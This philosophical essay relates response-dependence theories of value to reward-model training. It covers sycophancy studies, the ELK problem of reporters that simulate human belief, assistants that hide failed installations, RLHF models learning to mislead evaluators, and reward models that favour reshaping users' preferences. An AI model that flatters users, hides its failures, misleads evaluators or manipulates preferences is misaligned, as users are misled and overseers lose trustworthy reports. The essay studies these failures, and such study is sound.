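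The second response is less useful for training data, because a labeller's choice is an action. People can click "good" at will, even when they can't make themselves admire a speech. A contractor who expects to lose work after criticising the client's product has a real reason to click "good", and the resulting record looks the same as one produced by admiration. Payment per item also gives labellers a reason to choose quickly, and agreement checks give them a reason to guess what the others will say.

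Labellers asked which of two jokes is better may mark down the funnier one because it is hurtful. That could be a sensible answer, but a developer who treats it as a measure of humour will train a network to score cruel jokes as unfunny. Asking separately which joke is funnier and which is more hurtful would help, but the contractor who is afraid of losing work would have the same reason to answer both questions dishonestly.

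### What the model's error consists of

A reward model is trained to predict how the labellers a developer hired responded in the conditions they worked in. Suppose a user tells a chatbot about a remark they made to a bereaved friend and asks if it was insensitive. The chatbot answers that the remark was fine and the friend overreacted. A reward model predicts that 65 per cent of labellers will approve of this answer. When they are skimming, 70 per cent approve, because the answer is warm and well written. If the same labellers had time to check what the user said to the friend, 50 per cent would approve. Among suitable judges with time to check, 40 per cent would approve.

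The model's prediction is therefore 0.25 too high, measured against the suitable judges. These invented figures split the error into three parts:

| Part of the error | Calculation | Size | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting these labellers badly | 0.65 − 0.70 | −0.05 | More data of the same kind |
| Labellers working in poor conditions | 0.70 − 0.50 | 0.20 | More time and a chance to check |
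| Labellers who are not suitable judges | 0.50 − 0.40 | 0.10 | Different judges, or better-trained ones |

More data of the same kind removes only the first part of the error. In this case, the prediction rises to 0.70 and the total error rises from 0.25 to 0.30, because the model's mistake had been cancelling out some of the labellers' mistake. Accuracy on held-out labels, the usual test, would still improve.

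A developer can measure the second part by paying some of the labellers to review their work slowly, but can't measure the third until someone has decided who the suitable judges are. The split between the two parts also depends on which change is made first. If suitable judges who skimmed would approve at 0.65, then replacing the labellers first would remove 0.05, and giving the new judges more time would remove another 0.25.

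Even the figure of 0.40 measures only how many suitable judges approve of the answer, not whether it deserves approval. If it doesn't, two in five of those judges are wrong. McDowell's reply to López de Sa allows for this, since someone may blamelessly fail to see the force of a sound argument, and a person who is right may still be unable to persuade everyone else. So neither a split nor a majority among decent and careful people settles whether there is a correct answer.

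### Choosing the labellers

Developers already choose who judges and under what conditions. Ouyang and colleagues report that, for InstructGPT, OpenAI tested applicants and favoured those who agreed with its researchers about which texts were sensitive and which answers were better. OpenAI also changed its instructions during the project, telling labellers to put helpfulness to the user first when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. A labeller who followed both sets of instructions faithfully could rank the same two answers in opposite orders.

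A developer can specify some of the conditions for labelling without taking any view of what is good. Anyone can check whether labellers have ten minutes per item, access to a search engine and fluency in the user's language, just as anyone can check for Wright's noon light on a cloudy day. The developer can also require that labellers have no stake in the verdict. But choosing between truthfulness and helpfulness requires a view of what is good, because it decides how much each is worth. Rejecting an applicant who finds cruelty to animals amusing also requires such a view.

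A developer might try to avoid deciding whose responses should count by drawing labellers at random from the public. That would stop the company from selecting people who share its opinions, but it would also give people who enjoy cruelty the same weight as everyone else. There may be good reasons for doing this, such as fairness or distrust of companies that appoint themselves moral experts, but these are still moral reasons. So it seems that nobody can choose suitable labellers for moral questions without some view of what is good, although a company doesn't need a theory of ethics to exclude people who enjoy cruelty.

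It also matters whose response a thing calls for. The current version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitting Attitude Theories of Value* notes that something awesome calls for awe from anyone, while a shameful act calls for shame mainly from the person who did it. If an apology calls for forgiveness, it calls for it from the person who was wronged. A labeller can judge whether the apology deserves to be accepted but can't accept it, so the labeller's feeling of being won over is the wrong thing to record.

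People who choose judges by their own moral views can end up dismissing anyone who disagrees, and Simon Blackburn has accused McDowell's theory of encouraging this. In Blackburn's example, a bully at a boarding school teases a shy newcomer and "just sees" that this is fine. If moral judgement is like perception, the bully can dismiss any critic as blind. Ross and Turner (2005), in *Sensibility Theory and Conservative Complancency*, reply that moral sensibilities come largely from culture and can change with further training, as people can learn to hear jazz as more than noise. They add that Blackburn's own theory has no better way of dealing with the bully. This is a fair defence of McDowell, but a company that hires only labellers who agree with it can dismiss its critics much as the bully does, unless they have some way to change who gets hired.

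### Approval that flattery produces

People often like being agreed with whether or not they are right, so flattery is a useful place to look for a gap between the approval a response gets and the approval it deserves. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The standard early study, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) by Sharma, Tong and colleagues, analysed about 15,000 comparisons from a public dataset. It found that, other things being equal, agreement with the user's beliefs was among the features that best predicted which answer people preferred.

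"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" (2023) tested the reward model behind the language model Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. The reward model scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the misconception higher than a bare correction 95 per cent of the time. That figure probably overstates the problem, since the agreeable answer was also more detailed. When the correction came with a helpful explanation, it usually scored higher, but for the hardest misconceptions the agreeable answer still scored higher about 45 per cent of the time. People also sometimes preferred well-written agreement to the truth.

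In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o and withdrew it within days because it flattered users excessively. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company explains that it had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that the update's changes together weakened the main signal that had been holding sycophancy in check. Some expert testers had felt before the release that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because users who tried the update seemed to like it.

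*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), by Myra Cheng, Lee and colleagues, tested 11 language models and found that they affirmed users' actions 50 per cent more often than other people did, even when the user described manipulating or deceiving someone. The paper also reports two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot. Those who got the sycophantic version became more convinced they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers as higher in quality and trusted it more.

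These participants were judging answers about themselves. A contractor reading a stranger's conversation has less reason to enjoy the flattery, so the result applies more directly to ratings from users than to ratings from hired labellers. It does show that a reward model could predict users' ratings very accurately and therefore favour answers that leave users worse at judging their own behaviour.

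### Learning merit from second thoughts

A defender of reward models can reply that people's responses include much more than first reactions. Someone may laugh at a joke and then say that it wasn't really funny and they were just tired. People also criticise one another's verdicts, give reasons for their own, and withdraw praise when they learn it rested on a mistake. If McDowell is right that people settle what merits a response by this sort of argument, the arguments are evidence about merit, and developers can collect them. Children presumably learn from similar evidence to distinguish what they like from what deserves to be liked.

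This would probably help with the second part of the error in the worked case. Labellers who had time to check might often withdraw their approval when they learned what the user said to the friend. A model trained on enough of these reversals could learn to predict them, and so give lower scores to similar answers that nobody had rechecked.

*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) suggests how a model might do this without seeing a reversal for every kind of case. People value many things because they expect them to lead to something else they value. Someone who gets a flu vaccine usually wants to avoid flu. A model that represented this link, and not just the choice, could predict that the person would lose interest in a vaccine that didn't work. It could also infer that a smoker who believes smoking is harmless would want to stop on learning the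 truth. De Font-Reaulx leaves open whether an AI should then serve the want the smoker has or the one the smoker would have with accurate beliefs, and even a complete record of the smoker's psychology wouldn't settle that question.

Second thoughts can also be worse than first ones. People give up correct judgements because they are tired of arguing or because a friend disapproves, and they may offer respectable reasons afterwards. The problem of wrong kinds of reason therefore applies to changes of judgement too, since a model that treats every reversal as a correction will learn to predict when people give in as well as when they see a mistake. Some of these cases are easy to filter out. If a labeller changed a verdict after a threat, for example, the developer can discard the change without deciding whether the verdict was right.

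The bully is a harder case, because he may have no false beliefs to correct and no second thoughts to record. A model could accurately predict both what he would say about teasing after a year among kind people and what a kind child would say after a year among bullies. To use only the first prediction as evidence of what response teasing deserves, the developer has to count the bully's change as moral education and the kind child's as corruption, which brings back Wright's problem of saying who is suitable. McDowell would answer that humans have no neutral starting point either, and that we correct some of our moral views by relying on other moral views. A model might learn to do the same, but it would have to be able to use people's reasons to challenge those same people's verdicts.

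## Predicting what people would say, or tracking what they are judging

To challenge a person's verdict, a model must base its answer on something other than a prediction of that verdict. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) explained in *Eliciting latent knowledge* why it is hard to train a model to do this. Their main example concerns a plain fact, the location of a diamond.

An AI system guards a diamond in a vault. Its predictor takes the start of a camera recording and a possible plan, and predicts what the camera will show if the system carries out the plan. People watch the predicted videos, and the system chooses a plan whose video looks good to them. But if a thief puts a picture of the diamond in front of the camera, the video will still show the diamond as safe. To predict this video correctly, the predictor almost certainly has to represent the trick somewhere in its internal state.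 Developers therefore add a second network, the reporter, which reads that state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They train the reporter on people's answers in cases simple enough for people to be confident.

Training could produce either of two reporters. A *direct translator* reports what the predictor has computed about the diamond. For example, if the predictor records what is at each point in space, the translator finds the diamond's position and checks whether it is inside the vault. A *human simulator* uses only the plan and the predicted video to predict what a person who saw them would believe. The two reporters give the same answers wherever people judge correctly. When a thief fools the camera, the translator answers "no" and the simulator answers "yes".

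A reward model could also work in either way. Suppose a chatbot says it has checked a contract and found no hidden fees. A reward model that works like the translator would score this answer by its estimate of whether the contract contains hidden fees. One that works like the simulator would score it by whether labellers will believe the chatbot.

### What the labels can tell apart

Suppose the simulator and the translator seem equally likely before training. By Bayes' rule, each label multiplies the odds between them by the ratio of the probabilities they gave that label. On a thousand cases that people judge correctly, the two probabilities for each label are equal, so every ratio is one and the odds stay even.

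Suppose the data also include twenty cases in which something misled the labellers, and that the simulator gave each of these labels a probability of 0.9 while the translator gave it 0.1. Each label multiplies the odds in favour of the simulator by 9, so all twenty multiply them by 9 to the power 20, or about 10 to the power 19. Someone who began with odds of a billion to one in favour of the translator would end with odds of about 12 billion to one in favour of the simulator. Training a network isn't the same as applying Bayes' rule, but the usual loss gives the same ranking because the simulator's total loss on the twenty cases is lower by about 44.

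This happens only if the mistakes are systematic. When labellers click the wrong button at random, neither model can predict these mistakes, so neither gains an advantage. But a convincing picture of a diamond fools nearly everyone in the same way, so a simulator can predict the mistake.

Christiano and colleagues suggest several ways to reduce the harm. Developers could penalise an answer only when a person is confident that another is clearly better. They could also train a model to point out how a labeller might be wrong, and drop the cases that then seem doubtful. If a reporter needs 10,000 labels, Christiano and colleagues think training could tolerate only an error rate well below one in 10,000, and twenty misled labels would be twenty times that figure.

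With better labels, training no longer favours a simulator of uninformed viewers. If someone tells the labellers about the picture in all twenty cases, they will answer "no", and that simulator will fit badly. But a simulator of viewers who know about the picture fits the new labels as well as the translator does, so the labels don't change the odds between those two.

### Attempts to favour the translator

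Christiano and colleagues tested training strategies with a kind of game. One player proposes a strategy, and the other tries to describe a plausible case in which it would still produce a bad reporter. A single such case defeats the strategy, so the counterexamples show only that a strategy is not guaranteed to work, not that it would fail in practice.

Some strategies collect better data. For example, a person could operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label the case knowing what really happened. A simulator of an ordinary viewer would get these cases wrong. But a reporter could instead simulate a viewer who checks for every trick a human could think of, and it would miss only tricks that rely on something no human understands. AI assistants could help people understand more of these tricks. However, training a network may uncover some facts far more efficiently than any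 process that also explains them to people, and a simulator of the best-informed people would still miss those facts.

Other strategies penalise a feature that the simulator should have and the translator should lack. A penalty on complexity might favour the translator, because a simulator needs a model of human reasoning while a translator needs only a kind of dictionary. This fails if the predictor's representation of the world is so alien that the dictionary is more complex than the model of human reasoning. Christiano and colleagues thought a penalty on computing time was more promising, because a translator can reuse work the predictor has already done. It would help only if the training questions were hard enough for the time saved to matter.

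They also considered penalising a reporter for waiting until late in the predictor's computation, since the predictor should compute whether a thief has taken the diamond before it computes what the camera will show. But suppose a thief first tampers with the camera and will steal the diamond only if nobody can notice. The predictor can then compute that people will believe the diamond is safe before it computes whether the thief takes it, so the penalty can favour a reporter that reports what people will believe.

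Christiano, Cotra and Xu worked at the Alignment Research Center, which offered prizes for new strategies in early 2022. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* reports 197 proposals and awards totalling $274,000 ("ELK" stands for "eliciting latent knowledge"). It groups most of the proposals into families and gives counterexamples to each, including these:

| Strategy | Why it might favour the translator | How a simulator could still do well |
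|---|---|---|
| Reward answers that vary with what is really happening | A simulator gives the same answers whenever two videos look the same | It picks at random among the situations that fit the video |
| Reward answers that help another AI system with a task | True answers carry useful information | It passes on information in code, through its choice of words or its answers to questions nobody can check |
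| Penalise sudden changes of answer when little has changed | As a thief raises a screen faster and faster, a simulator's answer flips once the screen is too quick to see | A small change in the predictor's state can mean a large change in the world, like adding "not" to a sentence |
| Limit how much of the predictor's state the reporter reads | A translator needs only the part about the diamond | What people will believe may take less information to settle than what happened |
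| Train reporters for a series of gradually more complex predictors | A translator for one predictor should need only a small update for the next | A predictor may develop a new way of representing the world, and simulating people may be the easier way to handle it |

Another family of proposals routes part of the predictor's computation through a model of a person. *ELK Proposal* works out one version, in which the predictor must pass its partial work to a simulated human and then continue from the human's results. The hope is that the human can help only if the predictor translates the situation into human terms. But the predictor could instead give the human views from imaginary extra cameras. Those views would be accurate on the training cases, but a clever enough thief could fool the imaginary cameras as well.

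The problem may still be solvable. In 2021 Christiano put the chance of a solution that works even in the worst case at perhaps 50 per cent.

### Whether the two can come apart over value

Christiano and colleagues deliberately limited the problem to questions with clear factual answers and set aside questions such as how good an outcome is. They don't discuss response-dependence. Combining their distinction with it suggests an argument that neither they nor the philosophers discussed earlier make, which is that a simulator of the right people could never disagree with a correct translator about value. For kindness, it runs:

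1. An act is kind if and only if suitable subjects would approve of it in suitable conditions.
2. A model predicts exactly which acts those subjects would approve of in those conditions.
3. The model classifies an act as kind if and only if it predicts their approval.
4. So the model classifies all kind acts as kind, and no others.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and it means the model gets the extension of "kind" right. A translator that made no mistakes about kindness would give the same answers, so no case could distinguish the two. No parallel argument works for the diamond, because a good enough fake could fool the most careful viewers in the best light even though the diamond was gone. Someone could define suitable viewers as those whom no fake can fool, but that is the kind of "whatever it takes" clause that Wright's test excludes.

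The argument requires premise 1 to be true, but it doesn't require kindness to be response-dependent. If people's responses merely track kindness, however, the premise is only a hope that the best judges never make a mistake.

On McDowell's view, even good judges may fail to give an act the response it merits, which is one reason to reject premise 1. Calling those judges unsuitable would make the account circular, as Wright found.

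Premise 2 fails because the training data come from hired labellers rather than suitable subjects. One proposal in the prize results would train a model on verdicts from increasingly careful judges, in the hope that it learns to predict what even more careful judges would say. The Alignment Research Center answers that the model might instead simulate one particular judge who is better than any in the data but still fallible. If developers mark each label with the judge's level of care, the model has to learn how verdicts change as that level rises. It may still behave badly when asked about a level that no actual judge has reached.

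This objection is somewhat weaker for value than for the diamond. Even endlessly careful viewers may never find out where the diamond is if the thief used physics that no human understands. But if kindness is response-dependent and the series leads to suitable judges, the model has nothing to get right beyond their verdicts. It still has to extrapolate correctly from people it has observed to people it hasn't.

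Christiano and colleagues suggest handling value by predicting people. In their sketch, a person uses the AI's answers about possible futures to choose whom to trust with later decisions. The choice will often be the same person a day later, safe and well fed. That person chooses the next, and so on, and the AI acts on a prediction of how much the last person in the chain would like the result. This is one way to get closer to suitable judges without listing their opinions in advance. Christiano and colleagues offer it only as a rough illustration, and they don't claim that value consists in what the last person would like.

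Christiano and colleagues also describe how it could go wrong. In their example, a brilliant marketer picks a ten-second advertisement that leads someone, five years later, to devote their life to making paperclips, and no step along the way looks wrong to them. This person's considered view, predicted exactly, would favour paperclips. Christiano and colleagues suggest comparing this future with those in which the person saw other advertisements, since in nearly all of those they would think a world of paperclips was bad.

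But they also give a case in which the majority would be wrong. If most mixtures of air slowly drove people mad, most possible futures would contain mad judges. The AI would then need some reason to give more weight to judges who breathed normal air. Finding one seems easy enough, because anyone can describe normal air without taking a view about value. A normal upbringing is harder to describe this way, as the example of the school bully showed.

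The most important objection in practice is that the suitable conditions include knowing the facts. Suppose a carer tells a dying man's daughter that she sat with him all night. The carer was kind if she stayed, but not if she left at ten and made up the rest. To predict whether judges who knew what happened would approve, a model has to work out whether she stayed, which is the same kind of question as whether the diamond is in the vault. A model that predicts what people would conclude from the carer's message will predict approval either way.

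So even if kindness is response-dependent, a model can't judge it correctly just by predicting what people would say. Predicting what informed judges would say may be enough for the evaluation, but the model must also track the facts that would inform them. This limits the argument considerably, because labellers often see only a small part of what an AI system has done.

### Labellers who see only part of what happened

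*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses this situation mathematically. In its model, a person sees only some signs of what an AI system did and forms a belief about the rest. The person then compares courses of action by how good they would be on average, given that belief. Standard RLHF treats these comparisons as if the person had seen everything, so it rewards whatever looks best to them.

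One of their examples is an assistant that installs software and can suppress error messages, while the user sees only a log. Suppose, using invented figures, that a failure the user can see is worth −5, a failure the assistant hides is worth −10, and not trying is worth 0. If the log is empty, the user thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the assistant hid a failure and an 80 per cent chance that it never tried. An empty log therefore gets a rating of 0.2 × (−10) + 0.8 × 0 = −2. That is better than the −5 for an honest error message, so training teaches the assistant to hide its failures. The honest message would get the better rating only if the user thought the chance of a hidden failure was above 50 per cent.

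The user in this example has sensible values and rates the log correctly given what they believe. The mistake comes from treating the rating of −2 as a judgement of what really happened.

Lang and colleagues proved a general result for cases in which the same course of events always produces the same signs. Suppose the behaviour that is best by the person's own values doesn't score best in training, and the behaviour that scores best isn't truly best. Then the top-scoring behaviour must show at least one of two faults when compared with the truly best behaviour. One is *deceptive inflation*, in which the person overestimates the behaviour more and it looks better overall. The other is *overjustification*, in which the person underestimates the behaviour less but it has less real value. For example, an assistant might print a long log that the user doesn't want, because a silent success might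 look like skipped work.

Developers could try to correct for this by working out what the person believed, but Lang and colleagues proved that even perfect knowledge of those beliefs may not be enough. In the software example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed error messages, so the ratings reveal only the average value of the two behaviours. If the user thinks them equally likely and rates the log at 6, both could be worth 6, or suppressing messages could be worth 10 and leaving them on 2. The feedback can't rule out the second possibility, which would give the assistant a reason to suppress messages. Lang and colleagues tried the correction on four small problems with a simulated person, all of which the standard method got wrong. The correction found the best behaviour in three, though they attributed one of those successes to luck.

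Later work made the correction more realistic. People don't form beliefs about every detail of what a system did, so Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, describe events by a list of features that people care about. In simplified form:

true value = sum over features of (how far the feature is present × how much the person values it)

rating = sum over features of (how far the person believes it is present × how much the person values it)

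The two formulas have the same values and differ only in the facts. Lang and Forré give the example of a simulated robot hand that evaluators sometimes thought had grasped a ball when it was only in front of the ball. If developers know what the evaluators believed, they can count the approval as evidence that people value grasping, rather than as evidence that they value a hand in front of a ball.

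Lang and Forré proved that the ambiguity disappears if people's beliefs are varied enough. They are varied enough if every combination of features that can occur is a weighted sum of combinations that people sometimes believe they see. For instance, if labellers always believe that fast work is also careful, their ratings can't show how much they would value fast, careless work.

This is close to what the argument about kindness requires, since it estimates how labellers would respond if they knew the facts. But developers still need to know which features were actually present, which a direct translator would report. Lang and Forré suggest that the internal representations of large pretrained models might provide this information, but their theoretical paper doesn't test this.

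### Training that makes wrong answers more convincing

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment on whether training models for approval leads them to mislead evaluators. It compared models before and after reinforcement learning on two tasks. In the first, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Evaluators had the passage and three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the second, a model wrote a short program, and evaluators had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. The reading task used two reward models, one trained on judgements of similar arguments and the other on general preferences between chatbots. For programming, the reward was whether the program passed two simple tests, because evaluators tended to rely on tests of that sort.

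| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs approved, before | Wrong outputs approved, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model for this task | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' accuracy hardly improved. On the reading task, they learned to support wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more believable invented evidence. On the programming task, their wrong programs became harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate and their wrong outputs misled evaluators far less often.

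Later work casts doubt on how much this shows about ordinary RLHF. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the reward models for the reading task never received the passage, so they couldn't distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. The language model's input included so little of the passage that about 86 to 88 per cent of the questions were impossible to answer, which kept it from learning to answer correctly. They reran the experiment with the general reward model, a newer language model and the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training, and they found no sign that the language model was exploiting the reward.

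Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the study with human evaluators or rerun the programming task, though they found that the original code had also cut off about a third of the programming problems. When they removed the missing text again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed low, but the reward didn't rise at its expense. So a judge who can't see the facts doesn't always produce this kind of exploitation. They still accept that optimising for human feedback creates incentives to mislead people. The original experiment is best read as showing what can happen when neither the model nor the judge that trains it has the information needed to tell right answers from wrong ones.

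Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, tested a model acting as a shopping assistant that either had the relevant information or could tell that it was missing. Customers asked whether a product had a feature they wanted. When the available information showed that the product lacked the feature, the model still said or implied that the product had it in 11.8 per cent of cases before training for user satisfaction and 67.9 per cent after. When the information didn't settle the question, the figure rose from 20.9 to 84.5 per cent.

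Liang and colleagues also estimated the assistant's beliefs from the probabilities it gave to the options in a multiple-choice question. These estimates changed less than its claims did. The method is indirect, since training can also alter multiple-choice answers, and the models were small and from 2023 and 2024. Still, the result suggests that the assistant mostly kept track of whether the product had the feature but stopped telling customers. If so, the assistant still had the information a direct translator would need, even after approval training had made its own answers a poor guide to that information.

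## If people's responses change, does what is good change?

The customers in that experiment wanted the same things throughout, and training changed only what the assistant told them. But over longer periods people's standards also change, sometimes because of the systems they use. If whether an act is cruel depends on how people respond to it, a large enough change in their responses could apparently make a cruel act acceptable.

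Simon Blackburn raised this question in 1985 as an objection to comparing values with colours. If everyone came to accept the maltreatment of animals, he argued, it would still not be permissible, and people would have become worse. Some sensory qualities do seem to change when our responses do. Phenylthiocarbamide tastes bitter to most people and of nothing to the rest. If nobody could taste it any more, it would be natural to say that it had stopped being bitter, but hardly anyone would say that cruelty had stopped being bad if people no longer objected to it.

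### Whose responses count in an imagined case

The usual reply is to adopt the rigid reading, as McDowell did, and judge imagined cases by our own present responses. Railton (2003), in *Facts, Values, and Norms*, reprints an essay from 1998, "Red, Bitter, Good", whose formula for red works this way. Roughly:

x is red if and only if x would look red, in normal conditions, to normal humans as they actually are.

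The words "as they actually are" make the formula rigid. Whether a thing in an imagined world is red then depends on how it would look to people with our eyes, even if the people in that world have different ones. Without those words the formula is flexible, and what is red in each world depends on how things look to the people there.

The flexible and rigid readings give different answers in Sydney Shoemaker's case of colour inversion. Suppose everyone's colour experience changed overnight, so that ripe tomatoes looked the way cucumbers look now. On the flexible reading, tomatoes would have turned green, while on the rigid reading they would still be red and everyone would be seeing them wrongly. The rigid answer seems better, since the tomatoes themselves would not have changed.

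The rigid reading gives an answer similar to Blackburn's. Maltreating animals would still be wrong in a world that accepted it, because we, as we actually are, disapprove of it. But "actually" specifies a world but not a time. People in the actual world might come to accept maltreating animals fifty years from now, so the formula should refer to people as they actually are now.

### Vallentyne's argument that rigid accounts are objectivist

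Vallentyne calls Blackburn's kind of case the problem of "depraved reactions". If a change in the atmosphere led people to approve of torture for fun, a flexible account would imply that such torture had become permissible. A defender could instead appeal to how those people would respond if they were better informed and more benevolent. This reduces the problem, but what is wrong can still change with the people if those responses depend partly on what they are like.

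A rigid account avoids the problem, but Vallentyne argues that it does so by making wrongness independent of responses:

1. On a rigid account, an act is wrong if and only if a fixed set of people, with fixed dispositions and in fixed conditions, would disapprove of it.
2. These people disapprove of acts because of some feature the acts have, such as causing needless suffering. If several features have this effect, we can join them with "or" and treat the result as one feature.
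3. Since the dispositions never vary, an act in any possible situation is wrong if and only if it has that feature.
4. Features that go together in every possible situation are the same feature.
5. So wrongness is the feature that people were responding to, and has no essential connection with their responses.

Our responses would then help us pick out what "wrong" refers to, just as rivers and oceans help us pick out what "water" refers to. In both cases, the thing we pick out could exist without what we used to pick it out.

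Step 4 is the easiest to dispute. Yates describes a response-dependent property as the property of having some *other* property that causes our response, which suggests that there are two properties, not one as Vallentyne concludes. In *On the Metaphysics of Relation-Response Properties*, Spencer Smith (2024) also opposes collapsing response-dependent properties into the features that ground them. Vallentyne admits that the argument relies on one standard way of counting attributes. Someone who counts them more finely can reject the conclusion but still has to accept step 3, which alone implies that an act's wrongness doesn't vary with the responses of the people around it.

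### What the rigid reading leaves unsolved

Suppose that in 2125 everyone considers cruel farming permissible. If what counts as "permissible" always depends on people's responses in the speaker's own time, they are right to call it permissible and we are right to call it impermissible. We no longer contradict each other, just as two people in different cities don't if one says "it's raining here" and the other says "it's dry here". Vallentyne acknowledges that this kind of rigid account makes moral words work like "now" and "here". Blackburn wanted to say that the people of 2125 would be mistaken. The account lets us say this, but it gives them equally good grounds to say that we are mistaken.

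David Lewis imagined that we might have been disposed to value seasickness and petty sleaze. He considered using the rigid reading to deny that they would then have been valuable. But as Koons (2003) notes in *Why Response-Dependence Theories of Morality Are False*, Lewis thought this did more to "hinder the expression of our worry" than to remove it.

Vallentyne mentions the possible solution of tying the word for good to the responses of the people who first used it, so that everyone who inherited the word would be talking about the same thing. But those people may have had terrible moral views. Thompson (2006), in *Moral Value, Response-Dependence, and Rigid Designation*, points out that slavery was immoral even when many people believed it was permissible. An account tied to the responses of a slave-owning society might make its acceptance of slavery permanently correct, and one tied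 to our responses does the same for our own moral mistakes.

Defenders can reply that the account should use the responses we would have if we knew all the facts and imagined them vividly. Koons doubts that this would produce a single answer, because people's dispositions already reflect their moral beliefs. Under ideal conditions, someone committed to animal rights would probably still condemn eating meat, and someone else might still accept painless killing. Requiring people to start with the right commitments would be circular, and people with no commitments would respond too crudely to settle much. Koons calls the idea of a disposition untouched by moral upbringing a myth. A rigid account therefore can't simply assume that informed people would agree, although this doesn't show that they would always disagree, since people sometimes abandon a moral commitment when they learn more.

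### Yudkowsky's fixed computation

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky reached a similar view by thinking about how to build an AI. In *Morality as Fixed Computation* (2008), he imagines giving an AI the goal "do what I want". The AI scores each possible future by multiplying the amount of something the programmer wants by how strongly the programmer wants it. Twenty units of something wanted with strength 1 score 20, and 30 units of something wanted with strength 2 score 60. If the programmer's present wants are hard to satisfy, the AI does better by making the programmer strongly want something plentiful, such as iron atoms. Yudkowsky says that people don't evaluate futures this way, or we would be glad to be rewired to want plentiful things.

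Yudkowsky compares two calculators. When someone enters 2 + 3, one answers the question "What is 2 + 3?" and the other answers "What does this calculator output when someone enters 2 + 3?" The second can't be wrong, because whatever it outputs is the correct answer. Yudkowsky thinks moral thought is like the first calculator, so "right" refers to a fixed question that we may answer incorrectly.

*The Meaning of Right* (2008), an earlier post by Yudkowsky, describes this question as a function that takes only a situation as input. Its output depends on whether anyone died, whether people are happy, whether they control their own lives, and much else that nobody could write out in full. It doesn't also take a person as input and look up what that person wants. So if someone gave Yudkowsky a pill that made him want to kill, killing would still be wrong. The function also includes the arguments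 that would change his mind if he heard them, so his present values only approximate it. This improves on defining value by our present verdicts, because it allows those verdicts to be mistaken.

The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell reads this as a theory of rigid designation. On his reading, "right" means roughly "promotes life, happiness and so on", because those are the things the speaker wants, perhaps after some idealisation. The speaker's desires fix what the word refers to but are not part of what it means. Chappell objects that, on this theory, someone with a murderer's basic values could truly say "murder is right" in a slightly different language from ours, so we would be talking past this person when we ought to be disagreeing.

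Yudkowsky doesn't accept the label, because he cares about the thing that "right" picks out and not about how the word works. He also expects humans to share most of the computation. If they do, two people arguing about abortion are usually disagreeing about the answer to the same question. That helps explain ordinary disputes, but Chappell argues that people could share the concept of right and still disagree at the most basic level. Yudkowsky's theory doesn't seem to allow for such disagreement.

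In the comments on *Morality as Fixed Computation*, the philosopher Toby Ord asked which changes of mind are legitimate under the theory. Yudkowsky accepts a change that comes from learning a fact and rejects one that comes from a drug, but says that this distinction is itself a moral judgement. He also allows that hearing the same arguments in a different order might lead a person to different values. So even if morality is a fixed computation, we need some way to tell moral progress from interference, and Yudkowsky bases it on the morality a person already has.

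### Frozen and retrained reward models

Developers face a practical version of the choice between the two readings. If they train a reward model once and freeze it, it keeps scoring by past responses, which roughly matches the rigid reading. If they keep retraining it on new feedback, its scores change as people's responses change, which roughly matches the flexible reading.

Suppose a news app recommends either careful reports or angry opinion pieces each week. Users currently rate the reports 8 and the angry pieces 3, but a week of angry pieces would permanently change their tastes, and they would rate the reports 4 and the angry pieces 9. Suppose also that both reward models predict ratings perfectly when trained, and that developers train the app to maximise its total score over ten weeks.

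| | Frozen model | Model retrained every week |
|---|---|---|
| Scores before the change | Reports 8, angry pieces 3 | Reports 8, angry pieces 3 |
| Scores after the change | Reports 8, angry pieces 3 | Reports 4, angry pieces 9 |
| Total for ten weeks of reports | 80 | 80 |
| Total for ten weeks of angry pieces | 30 | 3 + (9 × 9) = 84 |
| Does it reward causing the change? | No | Yes |

The retrained model rewards the app for making its users angrier, although they would have given this a low rating at the start. This happens only if training counts rewards far enough into the future. At six weeks the two totals are equal, and over a single week the total for the reports is higher, 8 to 3.

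Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyse such cases mathematically in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In their main example, an AI can show conspiracy theories to a man, Bob. He rates this at −100 the first time, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates it at +100 each time after that. If each rating comes from Bob as he is at the time, the total is above zero from the third step onwards. They also prove a more general result about permanent changes that an AI can cause with a particular action. If the person's average rating could be higher after the change than it could ever be without it, then causing the change produces the highest total rating over a long enough period.

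Shortening the period doesn't always help. A misleading headline gets a click today but makes readers trust the site less later, so training a system only on today's clicks encourages such headlines more than training it on a year of clicks.

### Where the parallel breaks down

The frozen model holds more fixed than the rigid reading does, although it looks safer in the news example. Suppose users approve of a health article because they believe the treatment it recommends is safe, and researchers then discover that the treatment causes liver damage. The users' standards haven't changed, so on a rigid reading that uses informed responses, the article was never good. But the frozen model will keep scoring the article highly if it has no access to the discovery. It also keeps any mistakes that came from tired labellers or poor predictions.

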